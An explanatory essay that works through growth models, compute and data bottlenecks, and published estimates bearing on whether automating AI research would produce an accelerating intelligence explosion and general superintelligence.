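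Real researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually makes progress less than twice as fast. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers, *L*, to a power λ, normally between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress 2<sup>0.75</sup>, or about 1.68, times as fast. Henrich's model, where everybody attempts the same task and only the best attempt counts, implies a much lower λ, about 0.14 for a thousand people and 0.07 for a million.

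Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A second parameter, β, measures how much harder:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

The economist Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41.

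AI researchers change this because better software lets the same chips run more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's chips can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and the estimate assumes a model could do expert-level work with the roughly 500,000 tokens that models in one test used on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Doubling the software's efficiency would raise the number to 40 million without any new chips.

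So if *C* is the stock of chips, *L* is proportional to *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

with δ adjusted for how many researchers each chip can run. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and the growth rate rises with *A*. If λ and β are equal, growth is steady and exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

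Authors summarize this comparison with a number they call *r*, but they define it differently. Chan and colleagues use λ/β. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, uses 1 + λ − β, the power of *A* in the equation for its absolute rate of change. Both versions pass 1 when λ passes β, but otherwise they generally differ. For example, when λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, the first is 1.5 and the second is 1.25. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

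### How much the difference matters

With the same values, λ − β is 0.25. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 1.68/1.41, or 1.19, so each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. Swapping λ and β makes the difference −0.25, so each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before. In the table below, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress.

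| | λ − β = 0.25 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 4.5 months | 21 months |
| All ten doublings | 23 months | 45 months | 111 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, which takes less than two years in the accelerating case and more than nine in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 28 months. No real process can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then.

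### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that sustaining the same rate of progress takes more and more researchers in fields from agriculture to computer hardware. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed Bloom's data for the US economy in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%. Bloom's central estimate of *r* was about 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 with a different method.

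They also found that the data give only weak evidence that research effort affected productivity at all. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of figures are worth about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The number of researchers is also an estimate, which Bloom's team made by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of well-educated men.

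Software may differ from the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat. They measured *A* by the fall in computing power needed to reach a given playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. They then made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Uncertainty |
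|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimization) | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28 to 6.90 |

Stockfish has the best data of the software fields, and its estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing Stockfish's 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% growth in testing gives 2.4, nearly three times as much, but this shortcut works only if both series have settled into steady growth. The tests are also experiments, so the Stockfish figure may measure the effect of extra computing more than the effect of extra thinking.

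The other four estimates each rely on a single average rate of progress and a count of people who published papers on the subject. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate from a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, assuming that hardware doubled every two years.

Chan and colleagues use newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months of full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

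A λ of 1.40 is strange, though, because λ was supposed to represent the loss from duplicated work, and this value means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The data hardly constrain λ, and in Erdil's estimate for computer vision its 90% range runs from 0.3 to 6. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the forecast depends much more on whether *r* is above 1.

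Chan and colleagues list reasons why it might not be. Labs were buying far more computing power during the years the data cover, which may explain some of the apparent improvement in software. Economists have also tested the equation mainly on research efforts that grew by a few percent a year, not on a workforce that suddenly reaches millions. On the other side, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

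Treating better AI simply as more researchers is also a problem, because many mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one very good one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models improvements in efficiency and capability separately. More efficient software gives more AI labour per chip, while more capable software also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. As long as some of those tasks remain, they hold back the rest of the work.

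The research group Forethought combined evidence of this sort with its own judgement in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). It estimates a roughly 50% chance that software alone would sustain acceleration, rising to about 75% if AI also designs better chips and about 90% if robots also build chip factories. These are chances that progress would accelerate at all, ignoring regulation and other human delays, and Forethought calls the note rough. The feedback loops through chips are also slower than the software one, because new designs and factories take years.

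### Is the loop already strong enough?

These forecasts describe what would happen once AI did all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

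To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not clearly above zero. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point (1.09<sup>16</sup> is about 4), which is below the threshold. They think the engineers overestimated their gain. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

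The 15% threshold is also uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, and then 9% would be enough. Faster recent growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but is getting stronger.

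### Computing power as a limit

The growth equation assumes that researchers can make progress with whatever chips they have, but AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a lab with a million brilliant researchers and one computer, most of the researchers would be waiting to use the computer.

How serious this is depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A high σ means that a lab short of chips can make up for it with more thought, such as by designing better experiments. A low σ means that it can't. The usual formula for research effort is

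*F* = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where *K* is computing power for experiments, *L* is research labour, and γ is the weight on computing. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*<sup>γ</sup>*L*<sup>1−γ</sup>. Suppose γ is one half, *K* stays at 1, and *L* starts at 1 and grows.

| | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
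|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2 times as much |
| σ = 1 | 10 times as much | 1,000 times as much |
| σ = 2 | 30 times as much | 250,000 times as much |

When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort past a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas got easier to find over time.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. As computing got much cheaper relative to wages, the labs shifted their spending towards it. They were substituting computing for staff, so the estimate of σ was high, at 2.58.

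But the labs' biggest models were also growing, and a small experiment may reveal little about a big model. So Whitfill and Wu also calculated how many experiments at the scale of the biggest models each lab could afford. These experiments became more expensive faster than wages rose, yet the labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without such experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same spending records therefore support opposite conclusions about takeoff, depending on what counts as an experiment.

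The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab's computing for research was a constant one third of its computing for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%. The ratio of research to training computing is therefore nine in one source and one third in the other, a 27-fold difference, though the two may define research differently.

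Even the middle case, with σ at 1, would stop the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. λ is then multiplied by labour's share of research effort. If computing has a weight of two thirds, labour's share is one third, and their λ of 1.40 falls to 0.47, well below their β of 1.01.

One reply is that labs can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a lab can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change whether progress accelerates. For progress to accelerate, predictions from small tests would have to keep improving as AI improved. Chan and colleagues think that more research could produce better predictions, and that AI might also favour methods that need less computing or improvements that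 need no experiments. Byrnes's argument that good judgement reduces the measurements a scientist needs applies here too, but nobody has measured the size of that reduction in AI research.

A different problem is that some improvements work well only in large models. The transformer, for example, gave large gains at high levels of training compute and fairly small ones at low levels. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that algorithms for a model's main training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with

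capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute and min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could then discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest in reply that labs may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger ones. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. This is plausible, but progress would then have to come from a kind of research that the leading labs have had little reason to do, so their past rate of improvement is a poor guide to how fast that research would advance.

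### How long each round takes

In the growth equation, every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but real improvement comes in rounds, because a lab has to finish a better system before it can use it. Ord argues that most forecasts have neglected the length of these rounds, called the generation time.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example in 1985 of how shrinking rounds could produce an explosion. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work of making them faster. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than a day, only finitely many fit, and each adds a finite amount, so speed stays finite. Ord proves that growth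 can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough. If they do, even small gains in each round can be enough.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short, so he expects progress to speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then settle into a fast exponential, then flatten as it reaches some limit. The exponential phase could still be dramatic. If each round makes the software 1.5 times as efficient, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.25 a year with six-month rounds and about 130 a year with one-month rounds.

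Generation time matters well before software efficiency approaches infinity. Suppose λ − β is 0.25 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, but the lab can put its improvements to use only every three months. After two years the software is about 49 times as efficient as at the start. With continuous improvement it would be about 1,900 times as efficient.

The loops in games, proofs and AI training have very different rounds:

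| Loop | What one round involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 25,000 games of self-play, and training on them | About 22 minutes |
| Formal proof, checking only | One check of the whole Riemann proof | 3 to 28 minutes |
| Formal proof, including the search | The work on the Riemann proof, by Alpöge's timeline | 41 days |
| A frontier AI model | One main training run | 3 months or more |

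AlphaGo Zero could complete about 6,000 rounds in the time it takes to train one frontier model. This helps explain why self-play looked so explosive and why it is a poor guide to the speed of AI research. Its rounds also didn't get shorter as it improved, because each move always took 1,600 simulations. In formal proof, checking can be very fast while the search for something worth checking still takes weeks.

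AI labs can benefit from some discoveries before they build a new model. They can improve an existing model with further training, and a more efficient training method shortens the next run. Agents can rewrite the code around a model in seconds, but Ord expects these fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model inside them stays the same. Designing a new generation of chipmaking machines, by contrast, can take decades. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would limit progress. Ord suggests requiring labs to report their generation times, which would provide some of that evidence.

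### What checking, experiments and variety would change

Reliable checking would raise δ, because researchers would waste less time building on mistakes, and it would shorten each round. It would also raise λ, because a million agents are much more useful if a computer can pick out their best results than if people have to read everything.

These gains would be uneven, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network. Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI makes half of a system's computing 100 times as efficient, the whole becomes less than twice as efficient, and further work on that half adds almost nothing. A lab could therefore progress rapidly until few gains remain in the part that is easy to check.

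The need for experiments affects σ and γ and sets a minimum generation time. Better judgement about which experiments to run would let thinking replace more of them, which amounts to raising σ, but it can't shorten an experiment that has to run for three months.

Variety mainly affects λ, because copies of one model that share most of their ideas duplicate one another's work. METR measured something similar with agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. This evidence comes from one agent on one task, and a more capable model might keep making progress for longer.

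Variety could also lower β, because a new approach can make new, easy improvements possible. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, after years of small gains, when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

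## Whether an isolated data centre could reach general superintelligence

Automated AI research would first produce AI that is better at AI research. In many forecasts, general superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every kind of mental work, follows within about a year, with most of the progress happening inside data centres. The data centre would then be a very ambitious version of Byrnes's locked building. Mathematicians in that building could produce new theorems, but nobody would expect them to become good surgeons there.

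### Reed's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that general superintelligence would need wide and slow contact with the world. His premise is that skill needs practice. AI abilities are very uneven, which he takes as a sign that models get better at what they practise rather than at everything at once. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also points to Mechanize, a company that builds *reinforcement learning environments*, simulated tasks that score a model's attempts. Mechanize says each environment takes one engineer about a week and fixes one observed failure.

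Reed also argues that the data for most practice doesn't exist. People have written a lot about most jobs but have rarely recorded the steps of doing them. Programming is the main exception, because the code itself is a record of the work. He compares training a model on writing about other jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. If the internet had never existed, he guesses, getting models to program well would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other jobs are still in that position. Better sample efficiency, the ability to learn a skill from little data, wouldn't help where there is no data.

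Reed thinks a lab could not simulate what it lacks, because whoever builds a simulation has to know what success looks like. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept, by Reed's figure. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Schaul's worry about proxies would then apply to an isolated lab as a whole, which would keep raising its scores with no way to notice when they stopped meaning anything.

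Reed's last premise, which he calls more speculative, is about markets. Nobody knows what customers will pay for a product until someone offers it to them, so no dataset can contain that information beforehand. Reed credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but the other players make it useless by about the fifth minute.

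Reed concludes that AI would have to learn most skills through deployment across the economy. He would welcome a slower takeoff, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

The premise about practice describes how companies train models today, which automated researchers might change. The premise about markets is hard to dispute for any particular product, but it is weaker evidence about skill in general. A good manager who moves to a new industry also lacks its data, but usually still learns faster than a beginner. So the answer depends a lot on how much a learner's existing skills help in an unfamiliar job.

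### How much data a skill takes

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks today's models need far more data than people do to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. Companies train their best models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if you count the 16 years of life before that, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

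*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects to the driving comparison because people learn to drive only after about two decades of other learning, but Patel's figure already includes most of those years. He also considers the reply that evolution did our early training for us. The human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes, so he thinks evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in it, though it could have stored a good way of learning.

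Making models larger reduces the data they need, but not by nearly enough. The Chinchilla study, DeepMind's work on how models improve with size, fitted an equation of this form:

loss = *c* + *a*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *b*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. When a lab splits its computing power optimally between model size and data, the *N* term is about 0.82 times the *D* term. With infinite parameters the *N* term disappears, so the *D* term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss, and the lab could cut its data by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far smaller than a gap of many thousands.

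In the comments at Dwarkesh Podcast, one reader objected that loss is an unfair measure because people are much worse than models at predicting the next word, and pointed out that models learn quickly from material in their prompt (*in-context learning*). That is a fair criticism of the calculation, but it doesn't explain why robots and cars need so much data, since people and machines do the same task in those cases.

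Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also argues from the labs' behaviour, asking why companies pay to teach models one skill at a time, such as using Excel, if they expect to have a human-like learner soon. But he answers this in a later essay, where he explains that a company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of uses, so even very inefficient training can make money. The labs' spending is therefore weak evidence of what they expect.

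He leaves open whether AI that learns inefficiently could discover how to learn efficiently. Another commenter called that plan circular, but it isn't quite, because inventors don't need the ability their inventions provide. For example, people who are slow at arithmetic built calculators. The circularity would be a serious problem only if the research itself required efficient learning.

### Forethought's answer

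Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies to this kind of argument. Forethought agrees that today's methods would need huge amounts of data for every job, but expects automated researchers to invent a learning algorithm that is about as sample-efficient as a person, or more so. AI could then learn each job from roughly the amount of messy experience a human trainee gets.

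The article separates three ways in which a lab can be short of data.

| Shortage | Example of what is missing | Expected effect on a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more of what the lab already has | More encyclopedia articles | Little, because better software means learning the same things from less data |
| Quality: better examples of familiar skills | An expert's worked solution to a hard maths problem | Slower progress once the data is as good as the best human work |
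| Coverage: skills and knowledge that are absent | How to operate machines in a factory | Slower progress when AI invents techniques that nobody has written about |

Reed's argument is mostly about a shortage of coverage. Forethought accepts that this shortage will still exist for ordinary jobs after the intelligence explosion, but its main concern is whether shortages would stop the explosion itself.

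The quality problem comes from what Forethought calls the *human-quality ceiling*. Labs have improved their data by filtering out bad text and by paying experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build example financial models. This works because people already have the skill. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce its own examples by thinking for a long time, or build tasks harder than any that exist. Forethought thinks this is harder than copying from people but possible, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

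AI research has its own coverage problem, the *paradigm tax*. Today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, there will be only a few AI-written reports about it, and a model that learns inefficiently won't learn much from them. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on techniques it invents itself. In Epoch's test, for example, Fable 5 couldn't match SDPO's results even when it had the paper to read.

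Labs can address the data problems by generating varied practice material about each new technique or by improving how models learn. Either takes time and computing power. Forethought concludes that these problems slow every step without changing whether each step is faster than the one before. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the data problems, it might take six months and then a month and a half. Forethought would be surprised if they made the whole intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

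It is less confident that the explosion would start. AI systems have plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement, and this shortage could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Reed made much the same point to Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

### Does the handicap stay constant?

In Forethought's example, the data problems make both steps 1.5 times as long. What if they got worse from one step to the next? Suppose each step would otherwise take *q* times as long as the last, and data problems multiply the length of step *n* by *h*<sub>*n*</sub>. The ratio between one step and the next is then

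*q* × *h*<sub>*n*+1</sub>/*h*<sub>*n*</sub>

and progress accelerates as long as this is below 1. In the example *q* is 1/4, so the handicap would have to quadruple between steps to stop the acceleration. But 1/4 is an illustration, and estimates of the returns to AI research suggest a much milder speedup. On Chan and colleagues' average figures, each doubling of software efficiency takes 0.76 times as long as the last. The table starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months, as before.

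| Growth in the handicap with each doubling | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 18 months |
| 20% | 0.91 | 31 months |
| 32% | 1.00 | 45 months |
| 50% | 1.14 | 87 months |

The acceleration doesn't require the handicap to stay exactly constant, but it would end if the handicap grew steadily by about a third per doubling.

Forethought expects the handicap to stay constant because no step above the human-quality ceiling can draw on human data, so each step loses the same help. But the remaining work may not be equal, because as AI moves further beyond people, it has to judge harder and harder work with nobody to correct it. R-Zero had this problem on a small scale, and its majority answers became less accurate as its questions got harder. In mathematics, by contrast, Lean checks a superhuman proof by the same rules as a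 simple one. The handicap is therefore most likely to stay constant where AI has a verifier such as Lean, and most likely to grow where it has to rely on AI judgment.

The paradigm tax could also shrink or even disappear if models get better at learning from a few examples, because each new technique would be easier to absorb. A Forethought footnote describes another way this could happen. Data may have been getting harder to improve for years as it approached the ceiling, in which case past progress already includes a small extra slowdown each year. Above the ceiling that slowdown would end, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Forethought thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

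A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a harder problem. Good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, and that may take human-level sample efficiency. If so, the intelligence explosion couldn't really start until researchers had found the efficient learning algorithm it was supposed to produce. Forethought's case depends on AI making up for slow learning with speed, knowledge and numbers until it finds one. AI agents' weak research judgement in 2026 makes that uncertain, though agents can speed up research without being good at every part of it.

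### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Forethought argues that a very efficient learning algorithm could work on other kinds of tasks even if a lab developed it mainly on digital ones. It says people confuse whether a trained network transfers to new tasks with whether the algorithm that trained it does. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it, AlphaZero, can learn both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and gathering, and people use it to do string theory.

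AlphaZero is the weakest of these examples, because its three games are so alike. For StarCraft, DeepMind added human games and a league of opponents. The Transformer has transferred much further, but it still needs a lot of data in each new field, so its success doesn't show that efficient learning transfers. The brain is the best evidence, because people learn efficiently in fields that didn't exist when brains evolved. But brains evolved through millions of years of testing on real problems, which is also Reed's point.

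Researchers have tested the question more directly by having computers discover learning algorithms. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found a learning rule using only toy environments, and it worked reasonably well on Atari video games. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, reported that this rule still performed worse in unfamiliar environments. They trained a rule on levels chosen because it did badly on them compared with a known algorithm. The resulting rule did much better on Atari, even though all the training levels were simple grids. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) then discovered a rule using 57 Atari games. It performed well in unseen games with very different images and actions, and training on more varied environments improved it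 further.

Learned *optimizers*, which decide how to adjust a network's parameters during training, have a more mixed record. VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months to train and failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a simpler optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on 8-by-8-pixel images. It then trained a language model a million times larger than anything used in its own training. But people still had to set its step size, and part of its design came from Muon, a training algorithm invented by humans.

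Other results suggest that simple algorithms transfer better than complicated ones. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), a trained network needed about 100 times as much data to match one short program found by an automated search, though not all the discovered programs transferred well. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests in which learned optimization methods failed on unfamiliar kinds of problems while classical algorithms remained reliable.

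These experiments blur Forethought's distinction between the learning algorithm and the trained network. A learned learning rule is a product of training, and it can fit its practice problems too closely, just as a chess network does. In-context learning, one of Forethought's main hopes for efficient learning, blurs the distinction further because the learning algorithm would be inside the trained network, which Forethought agrees transfers badly.

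Reed objects that a lab can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better without real and varied problems to test them on. Forethought proposes that the lab develop algorithms on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths, and test them on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and government IT systems. The lab would also test them on a few physical tasks.

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, tried something similar with AI agents that write learning algorithms. They scored each algorithm on datasets the agent had never seen. The agents' algorithms mostly did worse than standard human-designed ones, and the gap was wider on the hidden datasets, which suggests the agents had fitted their algorithms to the practice data. The researchers then had a language model improve one agent's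 instructions over 30 rounds. In fields the agent hadn't practised, its Elo rating was 1,024 when the task changed each round and 983 when the task stayed the same. The margins of error overlap, but the rating rose steadily with the number of tasks.

Reed seems right that variety matters, and Forethought seems right that much of it can be digital. But none of these discovered algorithms had to learn a job outside a computer. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* notes that moving a reinforcement learning algorithm from video games to robots usually takes substantial effort and expert tuning, and presents Dreamer, an algorithm meant to avoid this.

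### Designing a drone

Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. Suppose a lab asks an isolated superhuman AI researcher to design a drone for Ukraine, using textbooks, physics simulators and everything published about drones. The AI could probably produce a light, fast and cheap design, but it would have no data on how the enemy will jam the radio this month or which parts soldiers can replace in the cold.

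Reed thinks the AI would perfect the design for its simulator, but the prototypes would crash. The AI would need advice from soldiers and several rounds of failure. Deployment would also change the problem, because the enemy would adapt to the new drone, much as a StarCraft player switches to a strategy that beats the currently popular one.

Forethought would presumably agree that the first prototypes might crash, but would expect the AI to learn much more from each crash. If the AI recorded only success or failure, it would need nearly 400 missions with each design to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one, whereas a good engineer with video and sensor readings might find a fault after one flight. Efficient learning reduces the number of rounds of testing but not the length of each round. If building and flying a new batch takes a month, a designer who needs three rounds instead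 of 12 will finish in three months instead of a year.

In both views, then, the AI leaves the data centre. They differ on how much it has to learn outside, and I think the drone example supports Forethought's view, because the feedback is quick and detailed.

Running a company is a better case for Reed. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in four months. But a four-month recording wouldn't show how a decision turned out ten years later. Old company records would fill part of this gap. Human executives also lack long experience of most of the decisions they make, so AI could match them without this long-term feedback. Becoming far better than them at long-term strategy might still take a long time.

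Companies may also refuse to share their data. Forethought expects AI developers to offer very high prices, or to train an AI that only the company that owns the data can use. But it admits that bargaining could fail. In its example, three firms sell bread, butter and cheese and earn $1 each. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third firm would take $4 of that because nobody could do without it. However they divide the $9, at least one firm gets $3 or less and would earn more by keeping its data. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that small delays in collecting and using such data could add several years.

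### What would tell the two views apart

| Observation | If Reed is right | If Forethought is right |
|---|---|---|
| A learning method developed only on code and maths meets an unfamiliar job | It needs nearly as much data as older methods | It needs about as much as a human trainee |
| Scores inside the lab keep rising | Results with real users rise much less | Results with real users follow, after some practice |
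| AI invents a major new training technique | Later models use it poorly without wide deployment | Later models master it from material that AI wrote |
| Training data passes the level of human experts | Each further gain takes longer | Progress slows once, then speeds up again |

Labs could start on the first of these now by keeping whole fields of work out of training and measuring how many hours of examples each new model needs to learn them. It is hard to guarantee that a field is completely absent from the training data when models are trained on most of the internet.

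It would also help to know how much past progress came from better data. Reed and Patel think most of it did, and Forethought considers it plausible that a large fraction did. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes isolating the effect of data. One way would be to train an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data, with the same computing power. If the new algorithm made little difference, past software progress would be a poor guide to what a lab could achieve without new data from outside.

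Predictions about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, are harder to use. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. People could disagree about whether that had happened, because continual learning includes both remembering a user's preferences and learning a new profession.

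The slowdown at the human-quality ceiling may be the hardest to interpret while it is happening. Suppose each doubling normally takes 0.76 times as long as the last, and passing the ceiling makes every later doubling take 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would. The first doubling past the ceiling then takes 14% longer than the one before it, which could equally be the start of a permanent slowdown. If Forethought is right that the slowdown is temporary, the next doubling would be shorter again, and only then could observers begin to tell the two apart.
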